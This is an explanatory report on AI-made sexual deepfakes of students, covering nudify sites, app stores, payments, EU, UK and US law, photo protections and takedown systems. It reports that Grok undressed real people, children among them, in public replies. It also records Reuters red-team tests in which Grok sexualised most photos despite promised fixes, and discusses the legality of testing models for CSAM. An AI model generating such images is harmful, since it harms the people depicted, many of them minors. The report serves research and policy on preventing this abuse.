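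The EU ban's section on NCII covers only realistic pictures that expose intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity. It leaves out partial nudity, so a fake bikini picture of an adult would normally be legal. EU law defines CSAM by sexual conduct or the depiction of sexual organs, so many bikini pictures of a 14-year-old may fall outside the ban's section on CSAM too. A company that wants to protect students therefore needs a stricter rule than the EU's.

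### Marks that identify AI images

EU rules have required labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI-made content generally since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply (Radel-Cormann, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, 2026).

A mark that identifies an image as AI-generated does not prevent anyone from making or sharing a sexual deepfake, though it can help the person depicted prove that the picture is fake. The police might also be able to learn from it which company's model made the picture, unless the maker ran an open-weight model and left the mark out.

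### Protecting a photo before posting it

Another approach adds invisible noise to the photo itself to spoil later edits. Qiwei and colleagues built BODYBENCH because nobody had tested this protection against nudify edits. Earlier tests mostly changed a person's surroundings, whereas a nudify edit replaces the body.

The 648 invented adults represented 27 nationalities and two genders, and were shown in four everyday settings. For each picture, the researchers prepared 11 versions of the area someone might edit. They protected the pictures, had an image model edit them, and measured how much nudity the results contained, how natural they looked and whether the person was still recognisable. The main score runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less nudity.

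| Protection | Edited area exactly as expected | Edited area slightly different |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| AdvPaint | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| DiffVax | 0.64 | 0.16 |

Unprotected photos scored 0.49 because the edits did not always produce nudity. Two of the protections scored lower than that even when the protected area exactly matched the edited area. DiffVax came second in the best case but left easily visible noise. People who post photos can't know exactly which area a stranger will edit, and with a larger mismatch between the two areas, even AdvPaint's score fell to 0.28.

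Earlier studies had reported better results because they measured how much the edited version of a protected photo differed from the edited version of an unprotected one, and counted a large difference as success. Two pictures can differ greatly in colour and background while both show a nude body. Qiwei and colleagues found almost no relationship between two of these measures and the amount of nudity (correlations of −0.16 and −0.18, where 0 means no relationship).

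BODYBENCH tested only one image model, an older one that the protections were designed for, and results may differ on newer models. It also notes that processing a photo can weaken the noise. And a girl can treat only the photos she posts herself, not the ones her classmates take. A school that recommended these tools would give students false confidence.

### Grok in January 2026

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok in everyday language to alter photos of real people, and the results appeared publicly in replies to posts. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok altered pictures to undress children and put them in sexualised positions, and that some pictures showed children being physically harmed. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* notes that users needed only ordinary photos that people had posted online.

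Because the replies were public, outside groups could collect them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 pictures from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted over 11 days. It found 101 sexualised pictures of children in the sample, which implies about 23,000 among all the pictures posted. Because the sample contained so few, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH used the same method to estimate that Grok posted about three million sexualised pictures of people of all ages.

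Vergnolle calls the 23,000 pictures CSAM and a minimum. The count supports neither description, because CCDH's definition of "sexualised" included people in swimwear or underwear, and an estimate from a sample can be too high as well as too low. The researchers also judged the finished pictures, not users' original photos, so some of the people may already have been wearing very little. Even if only a tenth of the 23,000 met a legal definition of CSAM, that would be more than 2,000 pictures in 11 days.

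A second nonprofit, AI Forensics, examined requests as well as pictures. According to Qiwei and colleagues, the two groups found that over half of the image-editing requests involving people were attempts to undress them, far more than the 1 in 10,000 in the classifier example. If half of 10 million daily edits were abusive, the same classifier would stop 4.95 million of them and still let 50,000 through. Neither count recorded the users' ages, so nobody knows how many of the pictures students made of their classmates.

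xAI responded in stages. On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of users but did not make the tool any safer. Several days later it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes, for subscribers as well. It also promised to block the generation of such pictures in places where they were illegal.

Nine Reuters reporters tested the new limits by uploading clothed photos of themselves and each other and asking Grok to sexualise them, often adding that the person pictured had not agreed. Grok produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta declined the same requests. The test was small and involved only adults, but it is good evidence that xAI's first fixes were incomplete and that better safeguards were already possible.

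The company also appears to have prepared little. According to press reports cited by Vergnolle, internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. X had published three yearly risk assessments, as EU law requires, but none covered Grok. One rated the spread of CSAM on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle found that X understood protecting minors mainly as checking users' ages and controlling what minors could see, which does not protect a child whose photo someone else uploads.

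The British communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and demanded an explanation by 9 January, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, reports that on 15 January Ofcom called X's new measures a "welcome development" but continued to investigate. The UK's privacy regulator also began an investigation, and the European Commission opened one in late January.

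Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* describes a plan for Ofcom's researchers to test both services in February and March, using accounts and devices that the regulator controlled, rather than relying only on what X told it. However, Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that British law restricts what Ofcom can do about chatbots that are not part of a social media service. The same model could therefore be covered by the law when it posts replies on X but only partly covered in a separate app.

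Eleven months after the episode, no British or EU regulator has reached a decision on Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October, when Ofcom narrowed it to illegal content, including intimate images and CSAM. Ofcom set aside the question of whether children could see pornography on X, after X fixed a fault in its age checks. If Ofcom finds a violation, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Vergnolle writes that the European Commission had not finished its investigation by early December.

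The problem also seems to have outlasted the January fixes. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit pictures still on the platform. That may mean xAI failed to delete old pictures, Grok was still making new ones, or both. In July, a British member of parliament asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

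### Testing when the test image is a crime

The most direct way to test a safeguard against CSAM is to ask the model to produce it. If the safeguard fails, the tester has created CSAM, which is a crime in the UK and many other countries even if the tester only wanted to make the model safer. A developer may therefore release a model without knowing how it would respond to the worst requests.

Testers have found partial substitutes, such as checking whether a model declines a written request and stopping before it generates a picture. They can also test with adults, as the Reuters reporters did, or with invented people, as Qiwei and colleagues did. But a company may have added stronger safeguards for children than for adults, or its classifier may be worse at recognising nudity in a younger body. Tests on adults can't show whether either is true, so there is very little public evidence on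 how well the safeguards protect minors.

In November 2025 the British government proposed allowing designated bodies to test whether AI systems can produce CSAM, with a group of experts to guard against leaks and look after the researchers' wellbeing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025). In the *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (2025), a Home Office minister said the proposed legal defence for such testing also covered NCII and extreme pornography. The government added the defence by amendment to a bill that became law on 29 April 2026. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that only certain parts of the Act came into force that June.

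The announcement promised that testing would make AI systems "incapable" of producing CSAM, but no test can guarantee that. If testers make 1,000 varied attempts and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by a standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of attempts). If 1,000 people a day tried to make CSAM, up to three a day might succeed. Testing is still worthwhile because it would find the much larger failures that Grok's users found first.

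The EU's new regulation allows the use of an AI system to generate CSAM where national law provides a "without right" defence, and it gives testing for compliance with the ban as an example. Radel-Cormann explains that this defence lets countries protect work with a medical, scientific or similar purpose. A tester's legal position may therefore differ between EU countries. As of 2025, US federal law had no specific exemption for such tests, so a company that generated CSAM to check its own model risked prosecution.

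### Whether the main safeguard belongs in the model

There is a good case for putting the main safeguard in the model. One model can serve many apps, so a single block may protect people from all of them. The block works before the picture exists, and it doesn't require the girl in the photo to know about the tool, change her privacy settings or report anything. The Reuters test suggests this is also practical, since three of Grok's competitors declined requests that Grok accepted.

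Open-weight models are the main difficulty, because people can retrain them to stop refusing requests. Ding and colleagues report that people have already made tens of thousands of variants of these models to produce non-consensual intimate imagery, mostly of women, and that the same is now happening with video models. A boy whose request a chatbot refuses could use one of these variants, or more likely a nudify app that runs on one.

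This is a serious objection, but convenience matters more than it implies. Open-weight image models had been available for years before Grok's image tools caused an outcry, and most people had never used one. The pictures appeared in large numbers once people could make them inside a platform that millions already used. A 14-year-old acting on a dare is less likely to set up a model on his own computer than to use whatever is on his phone. Safeguards in the popular chatbots would remove one easy option for him, though a nudify app is almost as easy to use. The counts of Grok's pictures cannot show how many of the users it later blocked gave up and how many went elsewhere.

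Developers of open-weight models can also filter the training data before release. Filtering has flaws, but its effect stays in every copy of the model and is harder to undo than removing a classifier. The EU's regulation similarly calls for safeguards that withstand foreseeable misuse "without significant technical modification". Which later corrections it requires depends on what is reasonable given how the developer released the system. A developer would probably not be responsible if someone heavily retrained its model to make CSAM, but could be responsible for releasing a model that made it on request. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so the limits of that responsibility may still change.

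A UK government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes a new offence covering AI models that someone has optimised to create CSAM. In August 2026 the official text of the Act still marked the offence in England and Wales as "prospective", meaning it was not yet in force. The offence would not cover a general-purpose model with poor safeguards, because nobody optimised it to create CSAM.

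Even a well-protected model can be put into a badly designed product. The Grok case supports Jiao and colleagues' point that testing models is not enough. A laboratory test might have found that the model would undress people in photos, but it would not have shown what would happen once X let users do this to strangers in public, underneath the strangers' own posts.

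## Studies of the app market: nudify apps, app stores and advertisers

In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 websites with nudify tools, which together drew about 40 million unique visitors a month. That total probably counts a person once for each site they visited, and nobody knows how many of the visitors were minors. The sites reach customers through search engines, social media and other ordinary businesses.

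### What the sites sell

In July 2024, Gibson and colleagues went through 20 nudify sites as a customer would, from opening the home page to trying to delete the account. Two researchers recorded the first ten sites separately and agreed closely (0.88 out of 1), and one of them recorded the other ten. The team collected the sites from campaign groups and "top ten" articles on Google, so the sample represents what a curious teenager would find first.

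Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in undressing women. Nine could also place the person in a sexual act. Ten mentioned that the user needed that person's consent, and seven required the person to be an adult, but only in their terms of service. Those terms, which users did not have to read, were the only protection for minors.

An image cost 31 cents on average at the cheapest paid level. Eight sites generated nude images for free but blurred them or put a large watermark over them until the user paid. A student without a way to pay may therefore get only an image too obscured to pass as real, although even a blurred nude of a classmate can humiliate her.

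### Requests for pictures of people nobody has heard of

The sites don't publish whose photos their customers upload, but people post requests publicly on the anonymous forum 4chan. Cui and colleagues used software to identify 16,876 requests for sexual deepfakes posted there between late January and early March 2026, and to sort them by whether the person was a celebrity. About 75% were for someone who was not.

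The study's better-known figure, 55.8%, is the share of finished pictures and videos that showed non-celebrities. It counts files, so one person may appear in many of them. The program that recognised celebrities was right on 88 of 100 test images. If all its mistakes went in the same direction, the true share could be as low as 44% or as high as 68%. The figure for requests would still be a majority with errors of that size.

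The category "not a celebrity" is broad, and Cui and colleagues did not count the classmates in it. For *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) read 1,000 opening posts from the same part of 4chan and found that 86% asked for sexual deepfakes. Users often described the people in the photos as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. Some of the classmates may have been university students.

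Only 23% of the forum requests that Cui and colleagues identified led to a matching picture, so a nudify site is a much more reliable source. Some of the forum's busiest picture makers also asked for the person's name and her relationship to the requester, so a student who asks for a picture there may also identify the victim to strangers.

### How a student finds a service

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue traced 161 million visits to the ten busiest sites from December 2025 to February 2026:

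| How visitors arrived | Share of visits |
|---|---|
| Directly, for example by typing the address | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 16.1% |
| Social media | 3.6% |
| Display advertisements | 2.7% |

Traffic data records only the last step in reaching a site, so these figures do not necessarily contradict Thorn's first survey, in which most of the young makers had learned of their tools through social media. A boy who sees an app's name in a video and types it into his browser counts as a direct visitor. The institute found TikTok accounts promoting nudify tools in return for free credits, including one video that suggested uploading a photo of "your crush". TikTok accounted for fewer than 4,000 of the recorded visits, a figure that probably understates its influence.

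The institute's simple searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo returned links to nudify apps on the first page, often through articles ranking the "best" ones. When the institute asked six chatbots for a list of such apps, all six refused. The searches came months after an August 2025 letter in which 47 state attorneys general urged the search companies to act. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta to Companies* suggested filtering out links to the tools.

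Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, directly controls advertising on those platforms. In June 2025 it announced measures against nudify apps and sued the company behind one network of these apps. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 600 copies of a single nudify advertisement aimed at British users between April and July that year. Some must have run before the announcement, and Meta took some down, but others stayed up for months. The advertisers spread the copies across many pages with stock or AI-generated profile pictures, so removing one page would not stop the campaign.

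Complaints continued in September 2026, when San Francisco's city attorney, Chiu (2026), wrote to Meta about advertisements that the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, had found and reported to NCMEC. Chiu pointed out that once Meta knows of apparent child exploitation, it must report it to NCMEC itself.

### The app stores

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women. People had downloaded the apps more than 705 million times, and the apps had earned $117 million, of which the stores take a share. These totals don't measure abuse, because many of the apps also have harmless uses, and most people who download a face-swapping app probably never use it to undress anyone.

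Apple and Google removed most of the apps on the list. But in March the Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched their stores using words commonly used to promote nudify apps and found numerous apps. In April the Tech Transparency Project reported that the stores still offered nudify apps and ran advertisements for similar ones, according to Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026). In May, 55 civil society groups asked state attorneys general to take legal action against both companies, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that joined them.

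By June the institute's searches returned nothing. This is progress for students, since most of the young people in Thorn's first survey who had made sexual deepfakes had downloaded an app from their device's store, as the boy in the Radnor case allegedly did. But keyword searches can miss nudify apps. A month later, San Francisco named 13 that were still on sale as face-swapping tools.

### Signing in, paying and staying online

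Ding and colleagues mapped these businesses together, using more than a hundred sources to sort the technologies behind AI-made intimate images into 11 kinds, from training data to payment systems. They did not measure how much each kind contributes, but their map identifies companies that could interrupt an incident between classmates before a school hears of it.

Twelve of the 20 nudify sites that Gibson and colleagues examined let users sign in with a Google account. A later Indicator audit, which Ding and colleagues cite, found the same on 53 of 85 sites. If Google withdrew this option, it would inconvenience users but stop few of them, because many sites also accept an email address and four of the 20 required no account to start making pictures.

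Restricting payments should be a stronger control, particularly over teenagers, who are more likely to have a bank card than a cryptocurrency account. Of the 20 sites, 17 accepted cryptocurrency, eight accepted PayPal and seven accepted credit cards. Gibson and colleagues cite an earlier case in which researchers traced an email spam network's profits to three banks and halted its business.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue followed the payment process on 28 nudify sites and found that some "pay by card" buttons led to a cryptocurrency payment, which makes it harder for card companies to recognise the seller. At least four sites accepted Telegram Stars, a currency for the messaging app Telegram that people can buy through Apple's and Google's stores. Teenagers can therefore use Apple's and Google's payment systems to buy currency for these sites, even though both companies ban nudify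 apps.

Eight of the 20 sites paid selected users a commission for bringing in customers. The disclosed rates ranged from 25% to 50% of each purchase. One site told prospective promoters that it had paid out more than $2.6 million in commissions. These payments help explain why articles about the "best" undressing apps appear in unlikely places.

Cloudflare delivers the pages of 58% of the 181 sites and Vercel those of another 16%, so the two companies could disrupt about three quarters of them. The institute found no sign that either knew what its customers were doing. It also warns that operators can move quickly to other providers, and many already run several sites. A closer look at the 28 sites revealed at least 12 groups of sites that appeared to share an operator.

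### What came back after removal

The best-studied closure is that of MrDeepfakes, a large website for sharing sexual deepfakes. It shut down in May 2025 after a company it relied on ended its service. The House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act one week earlier. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied how the closure affected three other forums. They compared each forum's deepfake sections with a weighted mix of its other pornographic sections that had followed the same trend before the closure. They estimated the effect as the gap between the two after the closure.

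Activity rose on all three. One forum received 737 more deepfake posts a week than expected, and the request section of 4chan received about 3,300 more posts of all kinds. The researchers conclude that the closure and the new law moved the activity elsewhere without reducing it.

Judging by the study's figures, migration probably explains only part of the increase. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in seven years, or about 134 a week, so its former users would have had to become far more active to account for the increase. On one forum, the rise also began in March, before either event. Image tools were improving at the time, which would increase posting in the deepfake sections but not in the ordinary pornography sections. The study is good evidence that closing one large site did not shrink the others, but it is weaker evidence that the closure caused their growth.

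AI models also reappear after removal. In 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, and users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another site, Hugging Face, according to reporting cited by Ding and colleagues. Cui and colleagues found that most of the sexual AI models shared on 4chan were available through a single archive, and that 63% of the models in that archive had been deleted from their original host at least once. Telegram bots that digitally undress people sometimes come with instructions for finding a replacement if Telegram removes them.

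Making nudify apps harder to find or pay for may still stop some students from making sexual deepfakes, because few are likely to hire a freelancer instead. Before these apps, someone who couldn't make a sexual deepfake had to pay someone who could, and a custom video on MrDeepfakes cost $87.50 on average, according to USENIX. People still sell such work. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* counted 593 offers of AI-made sexual content on the freelance site Fiverr, 87.6% of which broke Fiverr's rules.

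### San Francisco's lawsuit and letters

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites. People had visited those sites more than 200 million times in the first half of that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). By June 2025 the office had announced the closure of 10 sites. The legal campaign later expanded to 22 services, according to Mantzarlis's *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (2026).

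The closures do not seem to have reduced the overall market. The 16 sites had averaged about 33 million visits a month, while the ten busiest sites in the winter of 2025–26 averaged about 54 million. The comparison is rough because these are different groups of sites. A lawsuit against operators can also do little for a particular girl, because the pictures carry no mark showing which website made them. Yvonne Meré, San Francisco's chief deputy city attorney, told the Los Angeles Times that this is a serious difficulty for victims.

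On 16 July 2026, Chiu sent cease-and-desist letters to Apple and Google about 13 apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's, according to MacRumors' *Apple and Google Hit With Demand to Pull AI 'Nudify' Apps* (2026). The apps advertised face-swapping, but investigators found that the apps could put a person's face on an explicit picture or generate a fake nude. Apple and Google had 28 days to remove the apps and cut ties with the developers, according to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026).

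Chiu accused the stores of "aiding and abetting" illegal sales by hosting the apps, processing their payments and keeping a share, TechSpot reported. He probably focused on money because American law broadly protects online companies from liability for content that others supply. Apple and Google said they had removed many apps that broke their rules, including some of the 13, and were dealing with others, according to ChannelNews' *Apple and Google Face Demand to Remove AI ‘Nudify’ Apps*. The letters were demands, not court orders, so no judge has yet ruled on the argument.

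### Laws against the tools themselves

A few laws now cover whoever supplies the tool, and not only the person who makes or shares the picture:

| Place | What the law covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | The owner of a website, app or other service must not let users "nudify an image or video" with it, or do so for them | Passed 7 May 2026 |
| Tennessee | Knowingly possessing, distributing or producing tools "designed for the purpose of creating" illegal material | 2025 |
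| Arkansas | The state can sue a developer whose image generator someone used to make a deepfake, if it lacked "reasonable safeguards" | 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Supplying a nudify tool is a crime | Became law 29 April 2026, with different parts starting at different times |
| European Union | AI systems intended to make NCII or CSAM, or poorly safeguarded against it | In effect since 2 December 2026 |

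It is too early to say how well these laws work, and a ban can be hard to enforce against companies that hide where they are. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found one busy nudify business registered in both England and Belize, with terms of service under Estonian law. Rules are easier to enforce against app stores, but the UK's main online safety law does not fully cover them.

Every such law also has to distinguish nudify apps from software with innocent uses, such as virtual fitting rooms and apps that swap users' faces with those of film stars.

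Tennessee's law depends on what the tool was designed for. This protects the makers of ordinary photo editors, but a developer can call a nudify app a face-swapper and deny any other purpose. Investigators would then need other evidence, such as the developer's advertisements or the sample pictures in the app. Arkansas's law depends on how someone used the tool, so the state may have to wait until a person has been harmed before it can act. Ding and colleagues point out that an unused, purpose-built nudify app might be illegal in Tennessee but not in Arkansas.

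Minnesota makes a service responsible for what its users can do with it, whatever the service's purpose. Read literally, this rule could also apply to a careful company whose filter fails once. The safeguards test in Arkansas and the EU seems fairer for general-purpose tools, though courts and regulators will have to decide which safeguards are adequate. For an app whose home page offers to undress "any girl", a simple ban on supplying it should be enough.

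### What age checks could do

Since July 2025, websites that carry pornography have had to check the ages of British users properly. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that very few of the nudify sites it could open from Britain did so. Of the 20 sites in the American audit, six never asked about age, and five others showed nudity before asking.

Asking users their age does little to keep minors out. Thorn found that 47% of minors had used an online service before reaching its minimum age, most often by giving a false age. This is evidence against relying on self-reported ages, but it does not show that checks based on an identity document or a face scan would fail.

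A working age check could stop a 14-year-old boy from using a nudify site himself, but not an 18-year-old at his school or an older friend who makes the picture for him. It also wouldn't establish the age of the girl in the photo or whether she consented. Gibson and colleagues suggest that services for consenting adults could borrow methods from the pornography industry, such as requiring identity documents for the people shown and having a person review every upload. None of the 20 sites did anything like this.

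Asking teenagers to send identity documents to businesses that conceal who owns them is also risky. App stores and sign-in services are better placed to check ages, because many already hold an age for the account. A store could block children's accounts from downloading any app that edits realistic photos of people, unless the developer had shown that the app could not produce nudes. This depends on accurate app ratings as well as accurate ages. According to Gadget Review's *How Apple and Google Are Profiting From Non-Consensual AI Abuse Apps*, some nudify apps in the stores were rated for children as young as four, so a store that knew a boy was 14 would still have let him download them.

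## Hotline and takedown records: how images spread and are removed

Teenagers mostly share AI-made sexual content where few adults can see it. Common Sense Media asked 341 teenagers who had shared such content, or knew someone who had, how it spread among the teenagers they knew. The most common answers were social media posts that disappear (55%), private group chats (48%) and one-on-one messages (45%). No other channel, including public posts, exceeded 37%. The question also covered pictures of fictional characters, and only 44% said the content showed themselves or people they knew. But someone who shares a fake nude of a classmate has even more reason to avoid posting it publicly.

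A company that runs a private chat service can scan the pictures people send if its servers can read the messages. With end-to-end encryption, only the phones in the chat hold the key, so the company can't scan the pictures and depends on someone in the chat to report them. Software on the phone could check pictures before encrypting them, but critics object that the same software could be used to search private messages for anything else.

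A platform may be able to scan a disappearing post while it is up, but the girl it shows often hears about it only after it has gone, when the remaining copies are screenshots on other people's phones. Professionals also struggle with these posts. *There is literally zero funding* (2026) draws on interviews with "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports platforms in the EU must handle first. One said that vanishing posts on Instagram were hard to report or document.

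The students who receive a picture are therefore often the only people who can alert others early. Of the teenagers who had seen AI-made sexual content, 34% said a friend or someone they knew had sent it to them. Among 13- and 14-year-olds, the share was 43%.

### How hash matching works

Hash matching starts with a picture that someone has already identified. In a simple version, software shrinks the picture to a small grid of grey squares and records whether each square is lighter or darker than the next. This produces a string of ones and zeros, called a hash, which is too short to rebuild the picture from. An organisation adds the hash to a list that it shares with platforms.

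When a user uploads a picture, the platform calculates its hash the same way and counts how many digits differ from each hash on the list. If only a few differ, the software treats the two pictures as a match, and the platform can block the upload or send it to a reviewer.

Platforms have to allow small differences between hashes, because resizing or compressing a picture changes a few digits. Suppose a hash has 64 binary digits, each as random as a coin toss. Two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32 of them. If the platform accepts up to 10 differences, unrelated pictures would match about once in 100 million comparisons. If it accepts up to 16, they would match about once in 26,000. A company that compares millions of uploads with a long list would then get many false matches, so it needs people to check them. Amazon has human reviewers verify the matches on its photo storage service.

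A new sexual deepfake is not on any hash list, so platforms can find copies only after someone submits its hash. If the maker generates another picture from the same photo, that picture will have a different hash, which someone will also have to submit.

### Removal services for minors

NCMEC runs a free service called Take It Down for people who were under 18 in a nude or sexual picture. It accepts both real and AI-made pictures, and users can stay anonymous, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. The user selects the file on their own phone or computer, where software calculates its hash. Only the hash goes to NCMEC, which shares it with participating platforms. These platforms look for matches in the parts of their services they can scan.

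In the UK, the helpline Childline and the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove CSAM from the internet, run Report Remove. A young person sends in the picture or a link to it, and the foundation's analysts check whether it is illegal. If it is, they create a hash and try to have the picture taken down. This check makes mistakes less likely, but a frightened child has to let a stranger see the picture.

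These services work best for a teenager who sent someone a real nude and still has the file. A girl in a sexual deepfake may never have had a copy. If she asks a classmate to forward it, the classmate would be creating another copy and could be breaking the law. If she knows where the picture is, she can report the location to the platform or to NCMEC's reporting line, the CyberTipline.

### The 48-hour removal duty

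NCMEC's service depends on platforms choosing to take part. The removal duty in the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which the U.S. Congress passed in 2025, is compulsory, and despite the similar name it is separate from NCMEC's service. (The Act also makes it a crime to publish such pictures.)

The duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly carry material from their users, and to any site that regularly publishes intimate pictures without consent. Internet access providers and email are exempt, as are sites that mainly publish material they select themselves, such as a news site with a comment section.

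A valid request must be in writing and include a signature, which can be electronic, contact details, enough information for the platform to find the picture, and a short statement that the person depicted believes in good faith that they did not consent to publication. A parent can make the request if authorised to act for the child. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to remove any "known identical copies". The duty covers nudity and sexual acts, so a fake bikini picture would generally fall outside it.

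According to guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, the Act covers messaging and gaming services as well as social media, and protects people who have no account on the platform. This should help a girl whose picture is on an app she has never used. But if the picture is in a private group she can't open, she may be unable to tell the company where it is, and if the chat is encrypted, the company can't search it for the picture.

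If a boy posts a picture of a girl on Sunday evening and she reports it an hour later, the platform can legally leave it up for two days, until Tuesday evening, by which time her whole year group may have seen it. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) used a year of EU records from five large platforms and found that some content stayed up for weeks or months. In its simulations of how illegal content spreads, removal within hours greatly reduced the number of people exposed, but removal after delays as long as those in the records did not. The simulations were not specific to intimate pictures or to schools, where a small group of people who know each other could spread a picture even faster.

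The FTC (2026) began enforcing the duty on 19 May 2026, a year after the Act became law. It opened a website for complaints and wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. A platform that breaks the rule can face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. The FTC also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. A removal request does little against a nudify site that sends the finished picture only to its customer, because the site displays nothing for the victim to report.

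In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how to complain if a platform missed the deadline. By early December, the agency did not appear to have brought a public case against any platform for missing it.

### Whether platforms respond to reports

For *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline. It found some way to report sexual deepfakes on all except Apple's App Store. Some services, such as Bluesky, required people to log in first. Snapchat, which students used in both the Westfield and Sixth Ward cases, had no in-app reporting option specifically for deepfakes.

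Indicator looked at the forms but filed no reports, so its check can't show what happens after someone submits one. The Applied Social Media Lab's *Mapping the Burden* (2026), a Harvard study of reporting systems, found that the dominant platforms tend to leave a flagged picture visible while they review the report. During that time, a student's classmates can keep saving copies.

Hindi (2026) describes an audit of X in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* Researchers generated 50 nude pictures of people who do not exist, uploaded them to X and reported them while posing as the people shown. They reported half under X's rules against non-consensual nudity and half as copyright violations.

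| Type of report | Pictures | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violation | 25 | All, within 25 hours |
| Non-consensual nudity | 25 | None in three weeks |

X could evidently act within about a day when it chose to. Qiwei Li, who led the audit, concludes that the platform responds to legal pressure rather than its own policies. American copyright law gives companies a strong reason to act on copyright reports, because they can lose their protection from lawsuits if they ignore such reports.

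The audit covered only one platform, X, in 2024, before the removal duty existed. With no removals in 25 attempts, the true removal rate could have been as high as about 12%. X has since added a way to report content under the new Act, and repeating the audit with that option would be a good test of whether the law works.

Students can't rely on copyright claims to get images removed. The copyright in a photo usually belongs to whoever took it, so a girl may have no claim if a classmate took the original. Li also points out that even with a fast removal system, the person depicted has to find the pictures, report them and keep checking whether they have reappeared.

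### The risk of removing too much

Platforms risk a large penalty for ignoring a valid request but are protected from lawsuits if they remove a lawful picture in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that this encourages companies to "shoot first, ask questions never". She worries about false reports against trans people, sex workers who publish their own pictures, and political speech that the government dislikes.

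Platforms have an incentive to remove a picture even when the request is probably invalid. Suppose a moderator thinks a request has only a 1% chance of being valid. If the FTC punished every mistake, leaving the picture up would cost the platform about $531 on average, more than almost any single post is worth to it. The FTC will not catch every mistake, but a cautious company may act as if it could.

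The Act's wording adds to the risk. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that the removal duty may cover more content than the criminal offences. For example, the offences concerning adults exempt pictures that are a matter of public concern, but the removal duty does not. The removal provisions also set no penalty for knowingly false requests.

Supporters can reply that voluntary systems have failed badly, as the audit of X suggests, and that leaving up an abusive image is worse than removing a legitimate post by mistake, because a platform can restore the post but can't make classmates forget the image. This argument is strongest for images of minors, because there is rarely a legitimate reason to publish a nude picture of an identifiable child. Stanford HAI's *How Do We Protect Children in the Age of AI?* (2025) explains that American platforms already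 have to report and remove any CSAM they find, whether real or AI-made.

The objection is stronger for adults, whose lawful pictures may be taken down so that platforms can act quickly for everyone else. Lawmakers could reduce that harm without slowing removals for children, for instance by penalising deliberately false requests and giving people a quick way to appeal. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* calls on companies to publish figures on the requests they receive. Without those figures, it is hard to know how often either kind of mistake happens.

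### What NCMEC's AI figures count

The most widely quoted hotline figures are NCMEC's counts of CyberTipline reports linked to generative AI, which rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports did not involve anyone making an image, so the increase doesn't show a similar rise in AI-made abuse.

Press reports put the total for the first half of 2025 at 485,000, although a figure of 440,000 also circulates. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon sent 380,000 of the 485,000 after scanning the training data for its AI models for hash matches with known CSAM. According to Amazon, none of the material it reported was AI-generated.

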